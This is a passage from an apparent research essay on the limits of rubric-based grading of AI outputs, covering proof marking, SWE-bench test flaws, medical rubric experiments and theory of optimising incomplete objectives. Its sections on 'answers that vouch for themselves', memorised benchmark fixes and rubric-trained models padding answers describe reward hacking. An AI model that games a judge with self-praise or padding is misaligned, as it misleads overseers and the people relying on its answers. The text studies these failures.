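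2. The judge applies a deduction or a zero-credit rule only if the fault behind it occurs in this proof. Leaving out a step of the scheme is not a fault in itself.
3. If two items in the scheme fill the same logical gap, the judge awards only the larger one.
4. If the problem has a single correct answer and the proof gets it wrong, the judge gives partial credit for justified reasoning along the way.

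The policy handles the interlacing proof well. The judge can match the counting argument to the shared-position checkpoint and the interlacing argument to the last two checkpoints. The scheme for that problem limits a proof to 3/7 if it stops after the counting argument. Under rule 2, that limit doesn't apply because the contestant finished the proof, so she gets 7/7.

The policy is less clear about a proof in which no step plays the same role as a checkpoint. The judge can't deduct points for the missing step, but points come from checkpoints, and the policy has no rule for what to award instead. Since validity comes first, a complete and correct proof should get 7, but to award it the judge has to set the scheme aside and verify the proof without a rubric. The scheme is therefore least useful for the most original proofs, even though a judge is most likely to need help with those.

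An incomplete proof by an unfamiliar method is even harder to grade, because the judge must estimate how much work remains. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) point out in *RefGrader* that a judge may be able to solve the problem but not to finish it by the proof's method. That judge may not know whether the method can work. MathArena instructs its judge to give "conservative partial credit" when a step is plausible but under-justified. Progress by an unfamiliar method will probably look under-justified more often than the same progress by the official method.

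Two other parts of the prompt work against the policy. One is an instruction that the judge must follow the marking scheme when assigning points, although the scheme is supposed to be advisory. The other is a special rule for geometry proofs that use calculation, for example with coordinates, instead of a classical geometric argument. For the setup and calculations, the judge may give full points, one point less for a single minor mistake, or zero, and two minor mistakes are enough for a zero. The rule is defensible, since a calculation with errors may prove nothing, but it leaves a contestant who calculates less room for minor mistakes than one who follows the geometric argument in the reference solution.

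Three models graded each proof. If their scores differed widely, they read one another's assessments and graded again. The team then used the lowest score because it had found model judges too generous. As a result, one judge that fails to recognise that an unusual proof is valid can lower the final score even if the others accept it.

The judges don't seem to have rejected valid proofs often. After people had reviewed every solution, GPT-5.4's score stayed at 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rose from 73.8% to 74.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 46.4% to 47.0%. If the judges had rejected many valid proofs, and the reviewers had noticed, the corrections would have been larger. These results come from only six problems, with hand-revised schemes, and the reviewers could read the judges' explanations as they worked. For the two geometry problems, many models had produced pages of algebra,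 so the reviewers assumed that the three judges between them had found everything that mattered.

RefGrader, the system that Mahdavi and colleagues built, reduces the need for matching by starting with more reference solutions. They collected a large number of them from Art of Problem Solving, a forum where contestants post their work. Gemini 2.5 Pro then carried out five steps:

1. It grouped the reference solutions to a problem by similarity.
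2. It picked the group closest to the proof it had to grade.
3. It broke a solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divided 7 points among them.
5. It graded the proof against the resulting rubric.

If someone on the forum had posted an interlacing solution to the USAMO problem, the contestant who used interlacing would be graded with a rubric written for her approach.

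One version of RefGrader also tests for equivalence. It awards points for milestones, and a proof reaches a milestone if it establishes, by any method, the same intermediate statement as the reference solution or an equivalent one. Under such a rule, the USAMO checkpoint that names Rolle and Descartes would state only that a polynomial with distinct real roots never has two zero coefficients in a row.

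"Equivalent" is ambiguous here, however. In strict logic, any two true theorems are equivalent, since each holds whenever the other does. The judge needs a less formal standard, something like whether each statement follows easily from the other given the rest of the problem. Two competent graders could apply that standard and still disagree about whether the claim that no two polynomials share a zero position is equivalent to a claim about two zeros in a row.

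Mahdavi and colleagues compared the versions on Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to 90 difficult problems from IMO shortlists, and on solutions by various models that MathArena had graded in 2025. Adding milestones to a plain rubric reduced the average error from 1.49 points to 1.26 on the MathArena solutions, but only from 1.26 to 1.20 on the shortlist problems. Weighting each step by how hard it is to think of worked about as well, with errors of 1.33 on the MathArena solutions and 1.19 on the shortlist problems. Combining that weighting with milestones was worse than using either alone, with errors of 1.50 and 1.36. They suggest that the two ideas conflict because a step's difficulty is specific to one solution, while a milestone can apply to any solution.

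These averages cover ordinary and unusual proofs together, so we can't tell from them how RefGrader treats a proof unlike anything on the forum. Its second step always returns the closest group, even when that group has little in common with the proof. The grading step also counts a contradiction with the reference solution as an error, and two correct proofs can appear to contradict each other, for instance if they use the same letter for different quantities. Finally, the method depends on posted solutions, which exist for olympiad problems because thousands of people enjoy solving them, but don't exist for a question that nobody has answered yet.

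### Hidden tests as rubrics for programs

In SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, the marking scheme is a set of tests that the model hasn't seen. The model receives an existing software project and a description of a problem, then edits the code to fix it. The tests determine whether the edit passes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests. Some failed before the original programmers fixed the problem and should pass after the model's edit. Others passed all along and check that the edit hasn't broken anything else.

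Each test is a criterion and the computer is the judge. The formula is harsher than a weighted sum, because the edit has to pass every test:

$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{n} g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is again 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a single failure makes the whole score zero. The rail plan lost 3 points out of 10 to a badly chosen criterion in the delivery rubric, but a solution that fails a badly chosen test loses all its points. The computer also can't match an unexpected solution to an equivalent checkpoint, because it only runs the test and reports the result.

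These tests are also based on a reference solution. The benchmark's tasks come from the history of real projects, where programmers usually write tests to go with their own fix.

In an invented example, users complain that a calendar program crashes on dates before 1970. The original programmer fixes this by adding a function called `parse_old_date`, and her test calls it by name. A model repairs the existing date function instead. This stops the crash, but the test fails because `parse_old_date` doesn't exist, even though the users never mentioned a new function.

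By 2024, OpenAI had found that the tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific, that some were unrelated to the problem described, and that many problem descriptions were vague. It produced SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of 500 problems, partly to remove such cases.

The clean-up missed many flawed tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. The technology news site The Decoder describes two kinds of flaw. Some tests require particular implementation details, like the function name in the calendar example. Others check functionality that the task never describes, so a model can do everything asked and still fail. The Decoder gives the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, but OpenAI's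 figure applies only to the problems it audited.

OpenAI audited problems that models often failed. A task whose tests reject most correct solutions will end up in that group, so the flaws should be concentrated there. The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it covered, which is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. It doesn't show how many of the remaining 362 have the same fault.

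Even 16% is a lot for a benchmark on which the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If the tests for the 82 flawed problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer could score no more than about 84%. Flawed tests don't usually reject everything, though, because a programmer might happen to choose the expected name, or a model might remember it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that three leading models, including its own GPT-5.2, had memorised some of the original fixes. On a task with an unstated requirement, remembering the fix would help a model pass more than writing a sound solution of its own.

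OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reported an audit of that benchmark too. An automated pipeline examined the models' attempts, records of their failures and the details of each task, and flagged likely flaws. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

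A task can be "broken" because its tests reject valid solutions, but also because its description is ambiguous or its tests accept bad code. Models can still pass some broken tasks. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least about 70 of the broken ones.

OpenAI ran both audits and sells coding models that compete on these benchmarks. The Decoder notes that a compromised benchmark can make rival models look better than they are, which gives OpenAI a possible reason to want it retired. OpenAI is also building its own private tests. Other programmers can read the public tests and dispute individual cases, but the totals depend on OpenAI's judgement of which solutions were correct.

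When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it set out to remove tests that reject correct solutions, but by its own later count at least 82 problems with such tests remained. Reading a test alongside one known fix doesn't show whether the test would reject a different correct fix. Hasanbeig and colleagues make a similar argument about rubrics in general. The faulty tests became easier to notice once capable models kept failing the same tasks. As a model makes fewer real mistakes, false rejections also make up a larger share of its remaining failures.

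### Proof checkers

Complete proofs in a formal language such as Lean don't need a marking scheme, because a computer can check them directly. A person or a model writes each step so precisely that a program can verify that it follows from the steps before. The program doesn't compare the proof with a reference solution, so it accepts any valid route. If the contestant with the interlacing proof wrote it in Lean, the program would accept it as well as the official one.

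Someone still has to state the theorem, however. In ArXivLean, one of MathArena's benchmarks, a model translates claims from recent research papers into Lean and a human expert checks the translations. Having to write one complete statement instead of a complete list of criteria is a great improvement, but the statement can still omit something. If a translation leaves out a condition, Lean will certify a proof of the wrong theorem.

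Writing a proof in Lean is also much harder than writing it in English. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5, the best model it tested in spring 2026, proved 17% of ArXivLean's 41 statements but correctly answered 74% of research-level questions that had a checkable final answer. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much harder Lean is. Some of the Lean proofs would take thousands of lines, and the systems that specialise in such work can cost over $50 per problem. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, models will probably improve at this. Until they do, a model with a valid proof in ordinary mathematical language may score zero because it can't translate the proof into Lean.

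A proof checker also gives no partial credit. It rejects a contestant who settled every case with $n \ge 2k-1$ just as it rejects one who handed in a blank page, but a developer who wants to train a model on hard problems needs to reward partial progress. For programs, engineers can prove that the code meets a formal specification, but someone has to write that specification, and like a rubric, it is a list of requirements.

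Lean cannot check whether a vaccine delivery plan will work, because the charity's task involves roads, refrigerators and people, and nobody can state it as a theorem. Nor can anyone state most of the work that developers grade with rubrics as theorems.

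## Errors that no criterion names

A proof checker rejects a false step even if nobody foresaw the mistake. Under a rubric, a false statement loses marks only if a criterion covers it, so even a judge that applied every criterion correctly would give full marks to the lorry plan that freezes the vaccine.

A rubric doesn't need a separate criterion for every mistake, though. A criterion that requires the correct dose of a drug fails every answer that gives a wrong dose instead, including doses nobody imagined. But an answer can still pass if it is wrong about a fact the rubric doesn't cover, or if it gives the correct dose and then adds something false. For example, a delivery plan could specify keeping the vaccine at 5 °C, as a better rubric would require, but also include an instruction for the clinic to dilute it with tap water.

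Farrow and colleagues measured how often errors in medical answers change the score. They had OpenAI's o3 answer the questions, then had a second model insert a single error into each answer and change nothing else. The errors came from a list of 13 types, such as wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. The team scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. On all three medical benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. On HealthBench (1,921 pairs), the original answer scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Results were worse on HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics average about two criteria per question compared with about eleven on HealthBench, and the scores there separated the two versions barely better than chance.

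Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, assessed 117 answers with planted errors, two reviewers to each answer. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. One altered answer replaced acetaminophen or ibuprofen with aspirin for a child with an ear infection. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness, in children. The reviewers unanimously judged wrong doses and wrong numerical targets, such as those for blood pressure, to be serious, but these were among the errors that the rubrics detected least well.

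A tie can also mean that the judge overlooked an error that a criterion covered. But ties remained the most common result on HealthBench when Farrow and colleagues tried two other judges. In a separate test on pairs of correct and false answers, they deleted the criteria that check specific facts, and the share of ties among the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. This is direct evidence that removing criteria hides errors, but it doesn't show how often models make such errors when nobody plants them.

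### Judging the same answers with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults that a model develops on its own when it trains on a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain they did one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with a panel of three frontier models that took no part in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The strong judge agreed with the panel on about 92% of individual criteria, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

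Comparing the training judge's verdicts with the panel's on the same rubric reveals judge error. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison. In its medical run, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Both judges used the same criteria, so the gap between their scores does not show what the criteria leave out.

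To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of judges compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the judges checked each answer against the criteria. Without it, they rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and then gave each an overall score. They saw every rubric-free pair in both orders so that neither model gained from coming first.

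In the medical run with the strong training judge, the trained model won on 85.8% of prompts when judged with the rubric, but the untrained model won on 78.4% when judged without it. Of 500 prompts, 432 had a clear winner by majority vote under both methods. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, while the opposite happened on eight.

The next table shows the average rubric-free ratings on the medical test prompts. Its last column shows the changes for the same model on HealthBench questions, which were not used in training.

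| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the medical prompts, the trained model scored higher than the untrained model on completeness and lower on everything else. Its average rating for factual correctness was about 4, compared with close to 5 for the untrained model. A rating of 5 means one or two incorrect claims, and a rating of 3 means three or four. Each of the three judges preferred the untrained model, on 68% to 73% of prompts.

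Rubric-free judging also preferred the untrained model in the other three runs. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Judge error during training therefore seems to cause much of the decline, and it may cause some of the rest, because even GPT-OSS-120B credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. But the 85.8% comes from the panel's own reading of the rubric, so the training judge's mistakes can't explain why, when using the rubric, these three much better judges missed a decline that they saw without it.

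### Why faults are harder to list than content

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in what the criteria cover. A rubric's author can list the facts, warnings and formatting that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead, ramble or claim too much. To measure the imbalance, the team had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. They counted a criterion as about content if it rewards an answer for including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X," and as about faults if it forbids something or requires the judge to verify that the answer is correct.

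| Criteria | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical test prompts, content | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Medical test prompts, faults | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| HealthBench, content | 76.1% | 40.6% | 49.3% |
| HealthBench, faults | 22.5% | 71.2% | 70.9% |

The remaining 1% or so of the weight fits neither description. For criteria about faults, "met" means that the answer avoided the fault.

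After training, the model covered much more of the required content but was no better at avoiding faults. It improved most at including safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. It met 25.6% of the criteria requiring them before training and 60.4% afterwards, yet its safety rating, given without a rubric, fell slightly. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

This kind of imbalance rewards longer answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an extra sentence has a 5% chance of meeting a criterion worth 3 points, and a 30% chance of containing an error that would lose 5 points if the rubric covered it. If the rubric covers one such error in twenty, the sentence gains 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points on average and loses 0.30 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.075, so training favours adding it. If the rubric covered every error, the average loss would be 1.5 points, and training would favour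 leaving the sentence out.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found something similar in real medical rubrics by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a high-risk test that the patient didn't need changed it by only 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade the test. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points. Rewording an answer changed the reward by about a point, so the rubrics effectively did not penalize the needless test or the missing advice.

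Rubric authors do try to cover mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to add "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes, but it wrote them without seeing any answers from the model that would be trained. An author who hasn't seen those answers can list the mistakes people usually make, but will miss new ones and those that only a particular model makes.

Some rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, however, covered unlisted errors with a catch-all criterion, such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions." Criteria that ask the judge to verify correctness carried 3.6% of the weight. The trained model met them slightly more often than the untrained one, 39.1% against 36.2%, although its rubric-free rating for factual correctness fell. The two results may differ because the judge graded all of a prompt's criteria, about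 26 on average, in one pass and searched for errors less thoroughly than when it was told to count them.

The two methods of judging disagreed less on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to faults. Of 718 questions with a clear winner under both methods, rubric-free judging preferred the untrained model on 407, or 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics. That balance could explain why the two methods agreed more often, but not why the answers lost less quality, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics. A simpler explanation is that the answers lengthened less on these questions, by a factor of 1.7 instead of nearly 3.

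### How well the explanation holds up

Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between content criteria and worse answers as a correlation. For each of 200 prompts, they compared answers from eight stages of training, which removes differences between easy and hard prompts. Answers that met more of the content criteria than was usual for their prompt tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims had almost no relation to the criteria (−0.01). This suggests that the trained model made more errors mainly because it wrote more. Its individual claims may have been about as reliable as before, but a patient is still worse off reading more false ones.

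They trained each setting only once, so any one of the results could have come from an unlucky run. Later work makes that unlikely in medicine. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same model on the same medical rubrics with a different training judge. Judging with the same rubric-free prompt, GPT-5.4 chose the trained model's answers over the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time. Satisfaction of content criteria rose by 15.0 points and satisfaction of fault criteria fell by 3.2, close to the original figures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal for a newer model, Qwen3-4B, across three training runs.

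One way to test the proposed cause is to give the existing fault criteria more weight. When Ryu and colleagues did this, the trained model's win rate rose from 3.1% to only 8.5%, and on HealthBench it fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. Low weight is therefore a poor explanation by itself. The results fit better with the idea that the right faults aren't on the list, since raising the penalty for listed faults leaves the others unpenalized.

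Another of their experiments complicates that idea. They added two catch-all criteria to every rubric, one requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and one requiring that every claim be correct. Together they cover nearly any fault, but the win rate rose only to 4.3%. When the judge instead checked each sentence for necessity and correctness, and the reward combined the share of sentences that passed with the rubric score, the win rate rose to 44.0%. A long answer will almost always fail the first criterion. If all sixteen of a model's attempts fail it, they get the same score on that criterion, so training can't use it to favor the better ones. A count of bad sentences still distinguishes a poor attempt from a worse one. A rubric may therefore have to list a fault in a way that rewards partial improvement.

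*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of the problem to the weighted sum. Like vEnhance's olympiad contestants, a model can collect easy points and miss the one decision that matters. In one case, the trained model didn't mention calling 911 until more than two thousand characters into its answer. The experimenters measured appropriateness by scoring answers on physician-written criteria that training hadn't used. Training on a weighted sum cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, while the ordinary rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. When they grouped the training criteria, without rewording them, and gave points only if an answer met every criterion in a group, appropriateness after training was 34.9.

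That experiment shows that the formula matters, but changing it recovers only about a third of the loss. No way of combining the existing criteria can penalise a needless high-risk test that none of them mentions. The final version of the method adds to each group a clause describing how an answer could fail it, which is another way of listing faults. That version reached 36.8, well below the untrained model. Summing the criteria and leaving faults out of them probably both contribute to the loss, but the experiments don't show precisely how much each contributes.

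Another possibility is that rubric-free judges simply penalize long answers. Conciseness fell by far the most in Mahmoud and colleagues' ratings, and their prompt favors concise answers. They made conciseness one of the five dimensions and told the judge to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. "Rubric-free" here means that the judge has no criteria for the particular question, but it still applies five general standards.

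In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the maximum length during training shortened the answers by 42% but hardly changed their appropriateness (27.1 against 26.0). But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, because the trained answers had been about four times as long before the change.

The other experiment, by Ryu and colleagues, casts more doubt on the original finding. They used a second judging prompt, taken from Rezaei and colleagues, to evaluate several models trained with modified rewards. One of these models, whose answers were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's, won 20.7% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt and 88.6% under the second. Ryu and colleagues did not test the model trained on the plain rubric score with the second prompt, so it is unclear whether its 3.1% win rate would have held.

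The results also depend on which model judges the answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, they disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. For creative and other writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained model.

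The finding is therefore strongest in medicine, where the physicians' criteria, the ratings for factual correctness and judges from several companies all indicate a loss. In science, the result depends heavily on which judge is used. Models applied all these standards, including the physicians' criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as much as people agreed with each other, but this is weak evidence about the panel's overall preferences. Physicians reading the trained model's answers and marking the errors would provide better evidence.

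None of these results required a model more capable than the panel judging it. The trained model was far weaker, and the panel noticed the extra errors as soon as it was asked about them. If the model were more capable than the panel, the panel might miss the errors even without a rubric, and this method of exposing a rubric's gaps would stop working.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

Some faults appear only after training has begun, so a rubric writer would have to predict what the model will learn. In work cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, He and colleagues saw models write long evaluations of their own answers, which misled the judge. In work cited by Ryu and colleagues, Viswanathan and colleagues trained models on checklists, and the models began opening their answers with wordy preambles. Both teams responded by writing criteria against the behaviour they had seen.

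*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that the judge can give high scores to answers that claim to be correct or to comply with the rubric. To measure how much these claims affected scores, the experimenters searched for answers containing typical keywords and phrases and regraded them. The new instructions told the judge not to reward such claims by themselves, and the judge had to quote the text that supported each score.

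A response can exploit either kind of weakness by praising itself. Suppose the lorry plan ended with the sentence "This plan meets all requirements for safe vaccine transport." If a judge marks a criterion about safe storage as met because of that sentence, that is a judge error, and an instruction to quote supporting evidence should help. If the judge ignores the sentence, the score correctly applies the criteria, but the plan loses no points for it. The sentence could then mislead the charity into not checking the thermostat.

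Screening for phrases is also limited, because the experimenters can search only for wording they have thought of. A model that vouches for itself in words they didn't anticipate would pass the screen.

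## What omitted criteria do when a model is trained on the score

A rubric that omits a criterion gives some outputs the wrong score. If the rubric is used only for evaluation, it does no further harm. In training, the wrong scores also change the model, which then produces new outputs for the same rubric to score. Output quality can keep falling even if the rubric stays the same.

### How far one update can go wrong

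Rezaei and colleagues prove a limit on how much omitted criteria can distort a single training update. They wrote the proof to motivate an algorithm that adds criteria during training, but the limit applies to any incomplete rubric that meets the proof's assumptions.

Suppose that a complete list of true criteria exists for a task $x$. The rubric contains some of them, the set $A$, and omits the rest, the set $B$. As before, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and the verdict $g_k(o)$ is 1 if the criterion holds for output $o$ and 0 if not. The rubric's reward $R$ and the true reward $U$ are then

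$$R(o) = \sum_{k \in A} w_k\, g_k(o), \qquad U(o) = R(o) + Y(o), \qquad Y(o) = \sum_{k \in B} w_k\, g_k(o)$$

where $Y$ is the part of the reward that the rubric leaves out.

A policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ writes output $o$ with probability $\pi_\theta(o \mid x)$. Let $h(o) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$, the direction in which changing the parameters increases the probability of $o$ fastest. Statisticians call $h$ the score function, which is unrelated to a rubric's score. An update moves the parameters along the reward-weighted average of $h$. With a complete rubric, that average would be $G_U = \mathbb{E}[U(o)\,h(o)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the policy's outputs. The incomplete rubric instead gives $G_R = \mathbb{E}[R(o)\,h(o)]$.

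The error in the update is the difference between the two. Writing $W_B = \sum_{k \in B} |w_k|$ for the total absolute weight of the omitted criteria, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ for the length of a vector,

$$\lVert G_U - G_R \rVert = \lVert \mathbb{E}[Y h] \rVert \le \mathbb{E}\big[|Y|\,\lVert h \rVert\big] \le W_B\, \mathbb{E}\lVert h \rVert \le W_B \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

The first inequality holds because an average of vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths. The second holds because every verdict is 0 or 1, so $Y$ can't exceed $W_B$ in size. The third holds because a mean is never larger than a root mean square. If we call the last factor $H$, the error is at most $W_B H$.

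Adding a true criterion with the right weight moves it from $B$ to $A$ and lowers the bound by $|w_k| H$. Suppose the delivery rubric omitted three criteria: −5 for freezing the vaccine, 2 for arriving early and 1 for coming in under budget. The bound is then $8H$, and adding the freezing criterion lowers it to $3H$.

However, reducing the bound doesn't always reduce the error. Suppose an extra paragraph makes an answer clearer, worth 3 points, but also too long, worth −3, and the rubric mentions neither. The two omissions cancel, so they cause no error. If the rubric's author then adds only the criterion for clarity, the bound falls from $6H$ to $3H$, but training now favours the extra paragraph even though it makes the answer no better overall. Authors who find desirable content simpler to list than faults could easily make this mistake.

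The actual error can also be far below the bound. Rezaei and colleagues reach the same result slightly differently, using the fact that $h$ averages to zero. Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes nothing, so omitted criteria matter only if outputs differ on them. If every plan a model writes would freeze the vaccine, a criterion against freezing lowers every score equally and doesn't change the update. The criterion affects the update once some of the plans get the temperature right.

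If the error is shorter than $G_U$, the rubric's update still points partly in the right direction, and a small enough step improves the true reward. But $G_U$ may shrink as the model makes the easy improvements. Once $G_U$ is shorter than the bound, the proof no longer rules out updates that make the model worse.

The proof doesn't cover several things that happen in real training. It assumes that the true criteria form a fixed list and that their weights add up, but Sadler's point that some criteria matter in combination calls this into question. It also assumes that every listed criterion belongs on the list, which isn't true of the two that cost the rail plan 5 points. The same argument extends to such cases if the total weight of the mistaken criteria is added to $W_B$, but adding the missing criterion about freezing would not restore those 5 points.

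The proof also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes training in which the reward rose while stronger judges found that the answers satisfied less of the rubric. Some of the credit the training judge gave was for required content that the answers left out completely.

Finally, Rezaei and colleagues train on the normalized score, not the raw sum in the proof, so adding a positive criterion also reduces the influence of all the others. Their training method, GRPO, then compares each output with others written for the same task by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the delivery plans in a group name the person who will receive the boxes, and the scores are otherwise equal. After the division, this 1-point difference influences the update as much as a 5-point difference would. So when the listed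 criteria barely separate a model's outputs, training can amplify the small differences that remain.

The bound doesn't account for how capable the model is compared with the rubric's author. A stronger model might vary its outputs in ways a weaker one could not, making omitted criteria matter where they previously made no difference. That would increase the actual error, but it is an extra assumption about strong models. Rezaei and colleagues claim only that adding criteria tightens the bound, not that it recovers the complete list.

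### Where many updates lead

A bound on one update does not determine where thousands of updates lead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this with a model of a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and gives a robot (any AI system) a score to optimize that is based on only $J$ of them. True value rises with every attribute, and the score rises with every attribute it includes. Raising any attribute uses a shared resource, such as money or a reader's attention, and each attribute has a lowest possible level.

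They prove that if the robot's optimization settles at a state with the highest possible score, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a listed attribute, and get a better score. They point out that this result may not be bad. If a unit of the listed attribute is always worth twice as much as a unit of the omitted one, and both take the same resources to produce, the robot should put everything into the listed one.

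The result is worse when each attribute has diminishing returns. Suppose a model splits a budget of effort between a listed quality $a$ and an omitted quality $b$, and the true value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$.

| Budget | Best split | Best value | Split with the top score | Its value | Loss | Share of best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 1.31 | 71% |
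| 20 | 10 and 10 | 6.32 | 20 and 0 | 4.47 | 1.85 | 71% |

Training on the score can still help at first. A model that starts with a split of 2 and 8 has a true value of 4.24. As it moves effort towards the listed quality, the true value rises to 4.47 at the even split, falls back to 4.24 at 8 and 2, and ends at 3.16 when all the effort is on the listed quality. The score rises throughout, so a developer who checked the true value only early in training would think the rubric was working.

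Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in their example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the score. The true value eventually falls below where it started, whichever two attributes they include.

In the table, the loss has a limit because $b$ can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss can be as large as you like. Provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing every incomplete score pushes true value down to $u$ or lower, for every level of value $u$, exactly when the possible states worth at least $u$ form a compact set for every $u$. Compact here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than $u$.

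If $b$ can go negative, each unit below zero frees another unit of effort for $a$ but lowers the true value by 1. With a budget of 10 and a minimum of −10 for $b$, the top-scoring split puts 20 units into $a$, and the true value is $\sqrt{20} - 10 \approx -5.5$. With a minimum of −40, it is $\sqrt{50} - 40 \approx -32.9$.

These theorems apply to a language model only to the extent that the omitted qualities compete with the listed ones. Setting the lorry's refrigeration to 5 °C instead of −20 °C doesn't make it harder to meet the date, route or budget criteria, so the score neither rewards nor penalises freezing the vaccine. Some omitted qualities may improve along with the listed ones, since a model that learns more medicine could name more of the right treatments and make fewer mistakes.

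Completeness and accuracy seem more likely to compete in long medical answers, because every added sentence is another chance to be wrong. In the training runs by Ryu and colleagues, coverage of the rubric levelled off quickly, while the share of necessary and correct sentences kept falling. The theorem only partly explains this decline, because in its model a quality falls when lowering it raises the robot's score.

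A stronger model may have a larger budget or be better at finding whatever raises the score, and these have opposite effects on the value users get. With a larger budget, the table shows the value growing from 3.16 to 4.47, though the loss also grows, from 1.31 to 1.85. The stronger model trained on an incomplete rubric then only matches the weaker model at its best. Better optimization of the score lowers the value. With a budget of 10, a poor optimizer that stops at 7 on the scored criteria and 3 on the omitted ones delivers 4.38, while a thorough one delivers 3.16. A real improvement in capability probably brings some of both, and this calculation doesn't determine which effect is larger.

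The constant 71% also comes from the choice of square roots. If the true value is instead $\sqrt{ab}$, the top-scoring split is worth nothing at either budget, and the loss doubles from 5 to 10 at the larger budget. This formula is closer to the vaccine delivery example, where on-time delivery is worth nothing if the doses are useless.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by changing the score as the robot works. She lists the attributes for which another unit of resource would add the most value, lets the robot improve them a little, and chooses again. In the budget example, if she can list only one quality and the split is 8 and 2, she lists the scarcer one and stops the robot at 5 and 5. But if the robot moves everything to that quality before she looks again, the value drops to 3.16. Their guarantee therefore holds only if she intervenes often enough to keep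 up with the robot's changes. It also assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources. Without that assumption, she can only guarantee that she loses nothing, by switching the robot off immediately.

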